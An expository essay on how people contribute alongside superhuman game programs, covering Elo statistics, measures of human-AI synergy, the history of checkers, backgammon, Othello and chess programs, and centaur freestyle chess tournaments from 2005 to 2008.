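# Human roles alongside AI after machines surpass people in games and design

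## What it means to surpass people, and what it means for people still to contribute

Computer programs now play chess, Go and many other games better than the best human players, and AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing and training other AI systems. People stayed in these fields after the machines overtook them. Some played alongside the programs, some kept building them, and some decided what the programs should work on and whether the results were any good. Chess has the longest record of people continuing to contribute in this way. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first engine (a program that analyses positions and chooses moves) to win a match against a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player consults an engine during the game.

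### Three claims inside one word

"Machines have surpassed people at chess" can mean that a machine beat the champion in a match, that a machine reliably beats every person, or that a machine beats every team of a person and a machine, even a team that has a copy of the same machine. These claims need different evidence, and one can become true years before the next.

A match is a small sample. Suppose one player would win 64 percent of games against another in the long run, ignoring draws. The weaker player would still win a six-game match about 13 percent of the time and tie it another 24 percent. A match victory therefore proves that the machine can beat the champion, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it would.

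Reliability against every person is harder to establish. A Go program can be far stronger than any human on average and still lose repeatedly to a person who knows its weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a strategy that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Human experts could copy the strategy and consistently beat several other superhuman programs with it, although the attacking program itself played Go so poorly that even amateurs could beat it. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), proposes a standard under which a program should not make mistakes that a person would consistently avoid. The Go programs in its experiments failed the weakest version of that standard because they missed a defence that an amateur can find virtually every time.

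A person with an engine can always play the engine's move, and the team is then exactly as strong as the engine alone (leaving aside the clock). So the claim that machines have surpassed human-machine teams means that nobody can improve on the machine's choices by overriding them. This is much harder to achieve than beating unaided people, because a person can help a team without being able to outplay the engine over a whole game. They only need to catch some of its mistakes without adding more of their own.

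### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating, on a scale that the physics professor Arpad Elo devised. Only the difference between two ratings carries information. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's, the formula that Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sets out amounts to:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

E is the expected score per game, or the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. An expected score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

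At a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and E is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. At 400 points, E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and at 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player's expected score over a hundred games therefore falls from about 24 points to 9 and then to 1. The international chess federation instead uses a lookup table, which gives 0.76 at 200 points, 0.92 at 400, and 1.0 for any gap above 735 (FIDE, 2023).

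Actual results differ from the Elo formula's predictions when the rating gap is wide. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) reports a count by the statistician Jeff Sonas of games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points from 199 games, or 96.5 percent. The formula predicts at least 96.9 percent, because every gap exceeded 600 points. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, ran a broader test on about 2.1 million human games and nearly 100,000 games between engines. Human underdogs did somewhat better than the formula predicts, while engine underdogs did worse.

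The engines in Berg's sample had ratings from 2,901 to 3,496, while Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2,872. These ratings aren't directly comparable, because an Elo rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, and the engines earned theirs against other engines, on a separate list. Applying the Elo formula to the 624-point gap between Carlsen and the best engine therefore gives only a guess, that he would score a little under 3 percent against it.

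The formula also treats strength as a single number, which the Go results contradict. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, so no three ratings can place every winner above the loser. Even a large rating gap is evidence only of superiority on average against typical opponents. Supporting the claim about "every person" also requires a search for exceptions.

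### Augmentation, synergy and the human margin

Ratings compare one competitor with another. To find out what a person adds to a machine, a different subtraction is necessary, and the clearest statement of it for chess comes from Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a mapping study that sorts recent chess research by who plays, which part of the reasoning the researchers examined and how they measured success. Write P(H) for the result of the person alone, P(A) for the machine alone and P(H+A) for the two together, all on the same measure. Then:

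- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}
- human margin = P(H+A) − P(A)

Ciancarini and Pareschi define augmentation as positive when the person does better with the machine than without it, and synergy as the team beating the better of its two members. The human margin measures what the person adds to the machine, and it can be negative. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) draws the same distinction within synergy, separating beating the human from beating the AI.

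Synergy and the human margin differ while the person is still the stronger member. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment on classifying pictures of birds in which people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. The human margin was the combination's 17-point lead over the AI, and the synergy was its 9-point lead over people alone. Once the machine is the stronger member, the two quantities are equal, because both are then the combination's lead over the machine.

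A hypothetical chess test has 100 positions, each with two plausible moves, one of them right. A person alone finds the right move in 70 and an engine alone in 95. When they work as a team, the person sees the engine's choice and makes the final decision. The person accepts that choice in 90 positions and overrules it in ten, rightly in three and wrongly in seven, so the team gets 95 + 3 − 7 = 91 right. Augmentation is 91 − 70 = +21, so the person does much better with the engine than alone. Synergy and the human margin are both 91 − 95 = −4, so the team does worse than the engine alone.

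Campagner and colleagues classify every case by whether the human judgment, the AI judgment and the final decision were right. If the team never departs from an answer on which both members agree, the human margin (the team's accuracy minus the machine's) is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules the machine, minus the share in which the person wrongly overrules it. For yes-or-no decisions, the margin is positive only if more than half of the overrulings are right. A person's overall accuracy does not determine whether they help. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time can improve on a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, provided they can tell which cases the machine gets wrong.

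Unlike a yes-or-no question, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, a chess position may offer dozens of legal moves, so a player who correctly distrusts the engine's move can still replace it with another bad one.

The rule also shows why the margin shrinks as machines improve. In the example, the person could correct at most the five positions the engine gets wrong, but could spoil up to 95 it gets right. If the engine were right 99 times in 100, the person could correct only one. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". In clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong machine advantage could also erode people's habit of correcting the machine, which they call a "dominance trap". They also found that synergy persisted despite some human bias, as long as people and the machine tended to err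 on different cases.

The direct way to measure how much a person adds to a chess engine is to have the two play as a team against the engine alone, but frequent draws make the result hard to interpret. Equally strong engines in Berg's data drew between 46 and 84 percent of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. If 84 percent of games end in draws, a team that won all the remaining games would score 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58, which FIDE's table converts to a lead of 57 rating points. A small measured margin among very strong engines may therefore mean that the person adds little or that the game leaves little room to show it.

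### Why a study needs all three results

The chess example is misleading if any of the three results is left out. If researchers report only the scores for the person (70) and the team (91), the arrangement looks like a success, because readers can't see that the engine alone would have scored 95. It looks like a failure if they report only the engine and the team, which is unfair if a person has to make the final decision anyway. Without the person's own score, readers also can't tell whether the engine helped. For this reason, Ciancarini and Pareschi require all three results wherever the measure makes sense for all three. A study of how much a player learned from an engine, for example, has no engine-alone result to compare with, so it can establish augmentation but nothing stronger.

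Augmentation is sometimes the right thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose meta-analysis of experiments found augmentation but no synergy on average, point to settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. In those settings, a negative human margin is a loss that somebody has decided to accept. But it is a mistake to conclude from augmentation alone that people and machines do best together.

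The evidence for that stronger statement is thin. The mapping study covers 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 address choosing a move, while only seven address the benefit of combining people and machines, and none of the seven involves a language model. Even seven may be too high, since the category, according to the study, does not separate better human performance from genuine synergy. No second person independently coded the whole set, so the counts depend on the researchers' judgment. Evidence is also scarce outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 of them, under 9 percent, included a result for the AI working alone.

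### Partner, builder and principal

The human margin measures only what people contribute as partners, who work with the machine on the task itself. In chess, a person and one or more engines can play as a single competitor, called a centaur, with the person choosing the moves. People also contribute as builders, who design and train the machine, and as principals, who choose its task, judge its result, and permit or stop its work. One person can fill all three roles.

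A partner whose margin has fallen to zero may still matter as a builder, because the margin measures only what a partner adds to an existing machine. In the chess example, the engine's 95 already includes its programmers' contribution. Measuring that contribution would require comparing machines that people helped design with machines that other machines designed on their own. Games between centaurs and engines can't provide that comparison. Conversely, an automated process could take over the design of engines while players still caught a few of the engines' errors at the board.

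The principal's role is different because it includes choosing the measure P, which all the formulas above take as given. A machine's higher score on P does not show that P was worth maximising, or that anyone should have run the machine. Authority to stop a machine also does not depend on skill at its task. For example, a chess arbiter can end a game between two players who would both easily beat the arbiter.

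*AutoAnalysis* illustrates the separation. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers, so people had almost no part as partners in the routine work of the review. Vaccaro and two colleagues designed the pipeline, fixed the eligibility rules in advance and accepted responsibility for the conclusions. They checked the work lightly, examining samples of 30 papers at each of three steps, and describe this as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

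The main objection to treating the roles as independent is that judging a result takes some competence. In chess, a beginner can verify a checkmate, so the principal loses little ability to judge the result when the engine becomes much stronger. Where checking an answer takes nearly as much skill as producing it, someone who can no longer do the work may keep the formal right to approve it but lose the ability to do so sensibly. The roles can therefore weaken together even though none of them logically requires the others.

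Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that human value tends to shift to other tasks rather than disappear. They cite research on chess tournaments in which ordinary playing skill predicted results less well once strong engines entered, while skill in selecting, configuring and tuning the engines came to matter more. They expect people to stay useful in setting objectives, choosing tools and governing the process, even where intervening in single moves does harm. They added this interpretation of the literature after coding the studies, and the map does not test it. Even if they are right, people may not always find new ways to contribute, since a machine can learn to tune engines too.

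*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists questions that a joint team doing scientific work has to settle, including which member has shown more competence at each task, when to accept an AI recommendation automatically, and when a person must review it. Whoever answers those questions acts as principal, even if they decide to leave the task entirely to the machine.

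## How programs beat the champions, to 1997

The programs that challenged human champions up to 1997 played without a human partner; a person moved the pieces but chose none of the moves. People contributed by building the programs beforehand, and how much knowledge they had to write in by hand varied widely from game to game. Most of these programs searched through possible continuations and used an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stopped.

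### Search and evaluation

A game tree starts from the current position on the board and branches once for every legal move, then again for every reply. Its depth is counted in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose the program has three moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and positive scores favour the program.

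| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| B | −1 | not examined | at most −1 |
| C | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Move A is worth +3, because the opponent would choose the first reply. The first reply to B lowers the score to −1, so B can't be better than A whatever the second reply leads to, and the program drops it. The first reply to C leads to +4, which would beat A, so the program has to examine the second reply too, and that reduces C to +2. The program plays A after scoring five positions instead of six.

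This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program has already secured elsewhere in the tree (here +3), and beta is the equivalent limit for the opponent. Pruning gives the same answer as a full search, and it saves far more work in deep trees if the program looks at good moves first. With 35 legal moves in each position, roughly the average in chess, a four-ply search has about 1.5 million end positions. In the best case, alpha-beta scores only 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449 of them.

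Even with pruning, a chess program has to stop long before most games are decided. The evaluation function then supplies the score, in its simplest form as a weighted sum:

V = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ

Each F measures a feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. Builders can set the weights by hand or write a procedure that adjusts them.

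Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes errors. Berliner (1980), in *Computer Backgammon*, describes the "horizon effect", in which a program inserts a few forcing moves that push a loss beyond its search depth. The program then scores the position as if the danger had gone.

### From Samuel's checkers to a backgammon champion's defeat

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known early checkers program and worked on it through the 1950s and 1960s. He supplied the features, and the program adjusted their weights with experience, partly by playing against a copy of itself. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, and press reports claimed that it had beaten a master and even that it had solved checkers. Both claims were false, and Samuel had made neither. But they gave the impression that checkers was no longer of scientific interest, and most researchers moved to chess.

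Samuel also tried evaluation terms that combined several features, but they did not make his program play better. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) conjectures that this was because sudden jumps in the score caused occasional serious errors. A fixed weight can express only a feature's average importance, but a chess king, for example, should hide in the middle game and come forward in the endgame. If the builder writes a separate formula for each phase, the score jumps at the boundary, and the program may refuse a harmless exchange of pieces just to stay on the side with the better score.

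Berliner's remedy was to let the weights change smoothly with quantities that change slowly, such as the amount of material left on the board. Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world correspondence-chess champion, tested the idea in a backgammon program called BKG. A turn in backgammon has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so the search tree grows by a factor of about 400 with each turn. BKG therefore did no search. It scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the highest score.

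Berliner's group began work on BKG in 1974. In spring 1978, after about 30 person-months, the program was eliminated from a university tournament after losing its first two matches. The group spent another 13 person-months producing BKG 9.8, which used the smooth weights. On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, it played the new world champion, Luigi Villa, for a winner-take-all purse of $5,000. It won the seven-point exhibition match 7–1. The program ran in Pittsburgh and communicated by satellite with a robot at the venue, where a human assistant rolled its dice.

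Berliner himself concluded that Villa was the better player. The program had somewhat better dice and made at least eight doubtful or bad plays. When Berliner had BKG choose a move for each of Villa's 80 unforced decisions, it agreed with Villa 51 times. Of the other 29 choices, he judged one clearly better than Villa's and seven clearly worse, and left the rest for stronger players to settle. He estimated that a good intermediate player would win a match this short against a world-class opponent about one time in three.

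### Chinook against Tinsley

Marion Tinsley, the checkers world champion, was harder to beat by luck, because checkers has no dice and he had lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta started their program, Chinook, in 1989. A year later it finished second to Tinsley in the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him for the world title. When the American and English federations refused to sanction the match, Tinsley resigned his title and agreed to play anyway. The federations responded by creating a separate man-machine championship.

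Tinsley and Chinook met in London in August 1992, and Tinsley won four games to two with 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Chinook lost three games because of opening mistakes and forfeited another in a drawn position.

The team spent the next two years preparing for a rematch, and much of Chinook's strength came from people. The evaluation function had about two dozen main components. Schaeffer's group tried to set their weights with neural networks and genetic algorithms (which breed better settings from a population of candidates), but neither worked as well as tuning by hand. For the openings, the team obtained a database that Martin Bryant, who had written a rival program, had built largely from published analysis. Chinook checked it for months, which led to corrections in several hundred positions. The program also proposed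 more than 2,000 surprise moves. The team assessed each by hand and marked fewer than 100 for further study.

In endgames, Chinook looked up results instead of estimating them. Its database held the exact results of 148 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces, so it could often determine the outcome of a game within the first ten moves. The team also prepared specifically for Tinsley. They hid the new opening book in earlier tournaments and, just before the match, changed several parameters to make his study of Chinook's style less useful.

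The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. The University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records that Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws and the title passed to Chinook. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer the following week. Chinook then drew a 20-game match with Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player, and beat him in a second match in January 1995 with one win, no losses and 31 draws. In *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer (2019) calls the 1994 victory "bittersweet".

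Nobody can say whether the 1994 version of Chinook was better than Tinsley. The program's wider record is more informative than the forfeit. In 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and commercial programs, compared with seven of 99 in 1992.

### TD-Gammon and learning by self-play

While Schaeffer's team was tuning weights by hand, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM, TD-Gammon, set its own. His earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains the procedure.

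A neural network receives a description of the board and estimates the chances of each result. It chooses the moves for both sides by scoring every legal option. After each move, a learning rule changes the network's weights so that its last estimate comes closer to the new one, which it made with one more move of information. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the new estimate. For one output of the network, the rule is:

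wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Here w stands for the weights, Yₜ for the estimate at step t, and α for a small step size. The gradient ∇Yₖ gives the direction of weight change that raises estimate k, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and λ is 0.7, the difference of +0.1 applies at full strength to the 0.5 estimate, at 70 percent to the one before it, and at 49 percent to the one before that.

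Tesauro's network started with random weights, and some early games lasted thousands of moves. Given only the raw board and no expert examples, the best version matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. The network surpassed that level only after Tesauro added hand-made features from Neurogammon, such as measures of how strong a blockade was. He also supplied the network's layout, a two-ply search in later versions, and a 1970s formula for deciding when to double the stakes. The dice helped too, because they pushed the games into varied positions. Earlier self-play experiments in checkers and Go, which have no dice, had sometimes gone badly wrong.

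TD-Gammon did not take a title, but its results against top players improved steadily:

- Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points in 51 games in 1991, about 0.25 per game.
- Version 2.0 lost seven points in 38 games in 1992, about 0.18 per game.
- Version 2.1 lost one point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

The opponents differed and the samples were small, so it is clearer that the program improved than by exactly how much. Robertie thought the latest version would be the favourite against anyone in a long session because it never tired.

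The program also changed how experts opened the game. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This risks an immediate hit in return for a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon compared the options using rollouts, playing each resulting position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and splitting the two rearmost checkers did better. Robertie published the analysis in 1992. A few leading players tried the split and won, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

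Those tournament results matter because a rollout by TD-Gammon is not an independent check on its own judgment. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top ten players, also analysed dozens of the program's games and judged its positional sense far better than his own. He still claimed an advantage in some technical positions where a person could calculate the answer. A human partner who could recognise those positions might therefore have improved its play, even though Woolsey considered the program stronger in the positions that mattered most.

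### Deep Blue and Logistello in 1997

Hsu (1999), a member of the IBM team behind Deep Blue, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that he set out to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier special-purpose chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. His group's first chess chip, which only generated legal moves, had about 36,000 transistors and took six months to design. The Deep Blue chip had more than a million transistors and took over three years, because it also contained the evaluation function and a search controller. By 1997, the machine had 480 of these chips, 16 on each of the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer, and examined about 200 million positions a second. The supercomputer's general-purpose processors searched the first part of the tree, and the chips searched the last few plies.

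In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute their machine's success partly to its speed, but also to a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and "search extensions", which make the program look further along selected lines. The chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements around the king. The designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added terms for known weaknesses of chess computers. They set most of the values by hand.

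Grandmaster Joel Benjamin wrote most of an opening book of about 4,000 positions, with help from fellow grandmasters Nick de Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. For positions outside the book, the program used statistics from about 700,000 games to make its search favour moves that strong players had used successfully.

In February 1996, in Philadelphia, an earlier version of Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match 2–4. The team redesigned the chip and expanded the evaluation function before the rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. Three draws followed, and Deep Blue won the sixth game to take the match 3.5–2.5. IBM then retired the machine, so the two never played a longer series that could have settled which was stronger.

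The Othello match that August was much more one-sided. Michael Buro's program Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami, the reigning world champion, 6–0 at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton. The *Match Rules* allowed each side two hours per game, and the colours alternated. If the players had been equally strong, Logistello's chance of winning all six games would have been 1 in 64, ignoring draws.

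Buro's *Frequently asked questions about the match* compares Logistello's Othello match against Murakami with Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. It could still search to a similar depth, 13 plies or more, partly because an Othello player typically has only about ten legal moves. Murakami could study hundreds of Logistello's games and its published methods, while Kasparov had almost no information about Deep Blue.

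The two programs also got their knowledge in different ways. Logistello's evaluation came from an analysis of millions of example positions, and its opening book came from games against itself. Buro, who called himself a lousy Othello player, did not dare to interfere with its openings, but he kept improving the program. A change log hosted by the University of Alberta lists a repaired bug in the estimation of the evaluation tables (the new version beat the old one 57 percent of the time), then a better estimation technique, then extra training positions to fill gaps. Buro could do this work without being an Othello expert, though he needed to understand statistics and search.

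### Forecasts and the time it took

In the most famous early forecast, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer even to beat the champion in a match. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within a decade, and won.

Closer to the events, several experts erred in the other direction. Paul Magriel, a former backgammon champion who had helped with BKG, gave it a 35 to 40 percent chance against Villa, and Berliner thought that was too optimistic. The bookmakers' odds of 3 to 2 against the machine implied about 40 percent. BKG's one win does not prove any of these estimates wrong, especially in a dice game. In checkers, Schaeffer told Sports Illustrated (*A Checkered Career*, 1992) that his team had feared losing to Tinsley by a big score. Four years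 before Deep Blue won, Schaeffer, Treloar and colleagues (1993) suggested the match might be a prelude to what would happen in chess.

The time a program took to rise from amateur to champion strength depends on where the count begins. Chinook needed one year to reach second place in the US championship and five to take the title, but Samuel had been working on checkers in the 1950s. In backgammon, BKG lost to weak players, and about 15 years later TD-Gammon nearly matched the best. Chess took about 30 years from 1967, when the program Mac Hack began to play in amateur tournaments. The final rise from average grandmaster strength took about six of those years. Hsu's group had a machine at that level around 1991, brought it close to the elite by 1995, and beat Kasparov in 1997.

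### The last even matches

After Deep Blue's retirement, the best human players could still draw matches against commercial programs. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003.

In June 2005, Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, played six games in London against Hydra, a cluster of computers with reprogrammable chips for chess. After an embarrassing loss, Hydra's builders had hired the grandmaster Christopher Lutz to prepare its openings. Hydra examined about 150 million positions a second, slightly fewer than Deep Blue, but searched about 18 plies deep on average, compared with Deep Blue's 12. It won 5.5–0.5 using only half its nodes. That score corresponds to an Elo gap of a little over 400 points, although six games give only a rough estimate.

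Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006. This time he lost 2–4, with four draws, and in the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Deep Fritz ran on a PC, and any player could buy it. No reigning world champion has since played a serious match against an engine on equal terms, and later contests usually gave the human an advantage, such as an extra pawn.

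Hydra never lost an over-the-board game to an unaided person, but it lost a six-month, two-game match to Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who could consult other engines.

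## Centaur chess when the team was stronger, 1998 to 2008

Arno Nickel's win over Hydra came in correspondence chess, where a player can analyse for days before moving. Kasparov had already tried the same kind of partnership under a clock. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played a six-game match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. They agreed to consult a database of about a million past games only in the third and fourth games. The match ended 3–3.

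Kasparov called the format advanced chess. He expected it to remove blunders, and he said afterwards that a game was effectively over once either side had a winning position. León held more such events, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row before losing to Kramnik in 2002. These matches were all between centaurs, with no engine playing alone, so the results can't show what the players added to their machines.

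### Eight open tournaments

Freestyle tournaments made that rough comparison possible because an entry could be a person, a team or an engine running unattended. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was also developing Hydra, sponsored eight of them from 2005 to 2008. The German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele organised them on an internet chess server, and the series was known as the PAL/CSS tournaments.

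The first Freestyle tournament began in May 2005 with a qualifier. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 11 of the qualifier's 48 entrants went on to a main event with 43 starters, which titled players and leading computer teams could enter directly. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Two Hydra machines took part. One had 16 processors, played as "Zor_champ" without human involvement, and scored 3.5 points from eight games. The other, which had 32 processors and some human help, scored 4, although its operators had installed a new, poorly tested version two days earlier. Both machines missed the quarter-finals in the same month that Hydra decisively beat Michael Adams.

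An unknown entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, each time by a full point. It then won three knockout matches. In the final it beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a computer and a strong colleague, by 2.5–1.5. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly choosing the moves. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. Their US ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, while some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher.

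### How a team worked

Cramton, a school sports coach, and Stephen, a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary PCs and relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They did much of the work before the tournament. Stephen had run more than 10,000 engine games on the server, and the pair knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain types of position.

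During a game, they first listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the two engines' assessments.

Exploring a line in this way lets an engine search deeper. If the engine searches 18 plies from the current position, a person can pick a promising line, play eight plies of it on a second board, and restart the search there, so that the engine reaches ply 26 along that line. Cramton and Stephen considered getting past the horizon effect in this way one of their main strengths.

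All these elements appeared in the third game of the final, after two draws. Dobrov had already met ZackS's main line against the Sicilian Defence with a well-chosen move order, so the pair switched to a backup that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they pushed a pawn where White usually retreated a bishop, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game. By then they had two minutes more on the clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used about six. On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They moved the queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. Fritz rated Dobrov's position slightly better a few moves later, but ZackS won. The game shows the pair overruling their engines for a stated reason, though the result doesn't prove that the queen move was better than the engines'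 choice.

Other successful teams divided the work differently. *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006) contains accounts by the top two finishers in the fourth tournament. The winners, Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, sat about 250 kilometres apart, talked over Skype and used up to four computers. They did no special opening preparation for the final. Chytilek steered towards confusing positions and argued against the engines' suggestions. The runner-up, the Danish mathematician Dagh Nielsen, ran the engine Rybka on two machines. The faster one searched only for the best move, while the other listed the best two to four so he could see how many alternatives were worth checking.

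Running short of time was a shared problem. In the quarter-final against the international master Jörg Blauert, Cramton and Stephen spent so long analysing one knight sacrifice, without reaching a conclusion, that they drifted into a probably lost position. Blauert kept running short of time in the fourth final. Nickel thought time pressure was ten times harder to survive against an engine than against a person.

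### Does a better process beat a stronger machine?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) quotes Kasparov's 2017 book, where he credited the ZackS win to the players' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He drew the general lesson that a better process beats a stronger player or a stronger machine.

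ZackS scored 12.5 points from its first 15 games, which corresponds to about 280 Elo points above its average opponent, so it did more than win one lucky game. But a single decisive game settled the final, and nobody tested Kasparov's rule by having the same people and machines play with a better and a worse process. The players' later results were good but not dominant. They shared third place in the fourth tournament under another name, and the ZackS entry came 54th of 112 in the preliminary stage of the sixth. ChessBase reported that Cramton later reached the final of the eighth.

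The same event also seemed to support a more conventional conclusion. Just before ZackS won, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) argued that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest combination in chess, because six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with engines. That count proves little, since titled players may have made up a similar share of the main event. Stronger evidence comes from a game in which the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev beat the only unassisted engine in the quarter-finals. The engine let its pawns become stuck on squares of the same colour as its bishop, which restricted the bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until the bishop was a serious handicap, then won the endgame. ChessBase's commentator believed that engines of the time could not form such a long-term plan.

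The results of the second tournament, in 2006, supported Kasparov's rule less well. Zor_champ, the Hydra entry that had failed the year before, won. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, came second playing with his engine, and Rybka running unassisted came third. The time limit was shorter, at 45 minutes plus five seconds a move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The organisers planned to return to the longer limit so that people could contribute more.

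Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, state that a centaur won every PAL/CSS tournament. This is uncertain for the second tournament, because Nickel does not say whether anyone intervened in the play of the winner, Zor_champ. Zor_champ probably had human help by the fourth tournament, since Nielsen counted only two pure engines among the finalists and Nickel's account suggests they were other entries, but this is only indirect evidence about the second.

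Nielsen also made a broader argument for centaurs, based on the fourth tournament, where pure engines made up 30 to 50 percent of the preliminary field but only two of the ten finalists. If engines had been as good as the other entries, two or fewer would still have qualified by chance about 5 to 38 percent of the time, depending on their share of the field, so the shortfall is suggestive at best. One of the two, Nebula, lost its last game and would have tied for first if it had won.

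In June 2007, engines playing alone caught up with centaurs in the qualifying stage. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants in the sixth tournament let their engines play alone, as did five of the ten qualifiers. An unattended copy of Rybka running on 32 processors finished first in the qualifying stage, but Rajlich, playing as a centaur, won the final.

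### Judging the moves instead of the results

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan analyzed moves because a tournament gives each entry hundreds of them but only a handful of results. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by computers in 2005 to 2008. A performance was one entry's play in an event, or a ten-game segment of a long engine match, and had to contain at least 100 moves. Regan used the engine Stockfish 4, released in 2013, to search each position to a depth of 19 plies. He calculated how often the player chose Stockfish's top-ranked move and how much worse the player's moves were on average by Stockfish's evaluation.

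If the two groups had played equally well, freestyle entries should have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. They took 85 when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by average error.

The two measures can rank players differently because some mismatches lose nothing and others lose a lot. Suppose a team differs from Stockfish on 25 moves out of 100, and five of those lose half a pawn each while the others lose nothing. Its total error is 2.5 pawns. An engine that differs on 40 moves out of 100 and loses a twentieth of a pawn on each has a total error of 2 pawns, so its average error is smaller even though it matches Stockfish less often.

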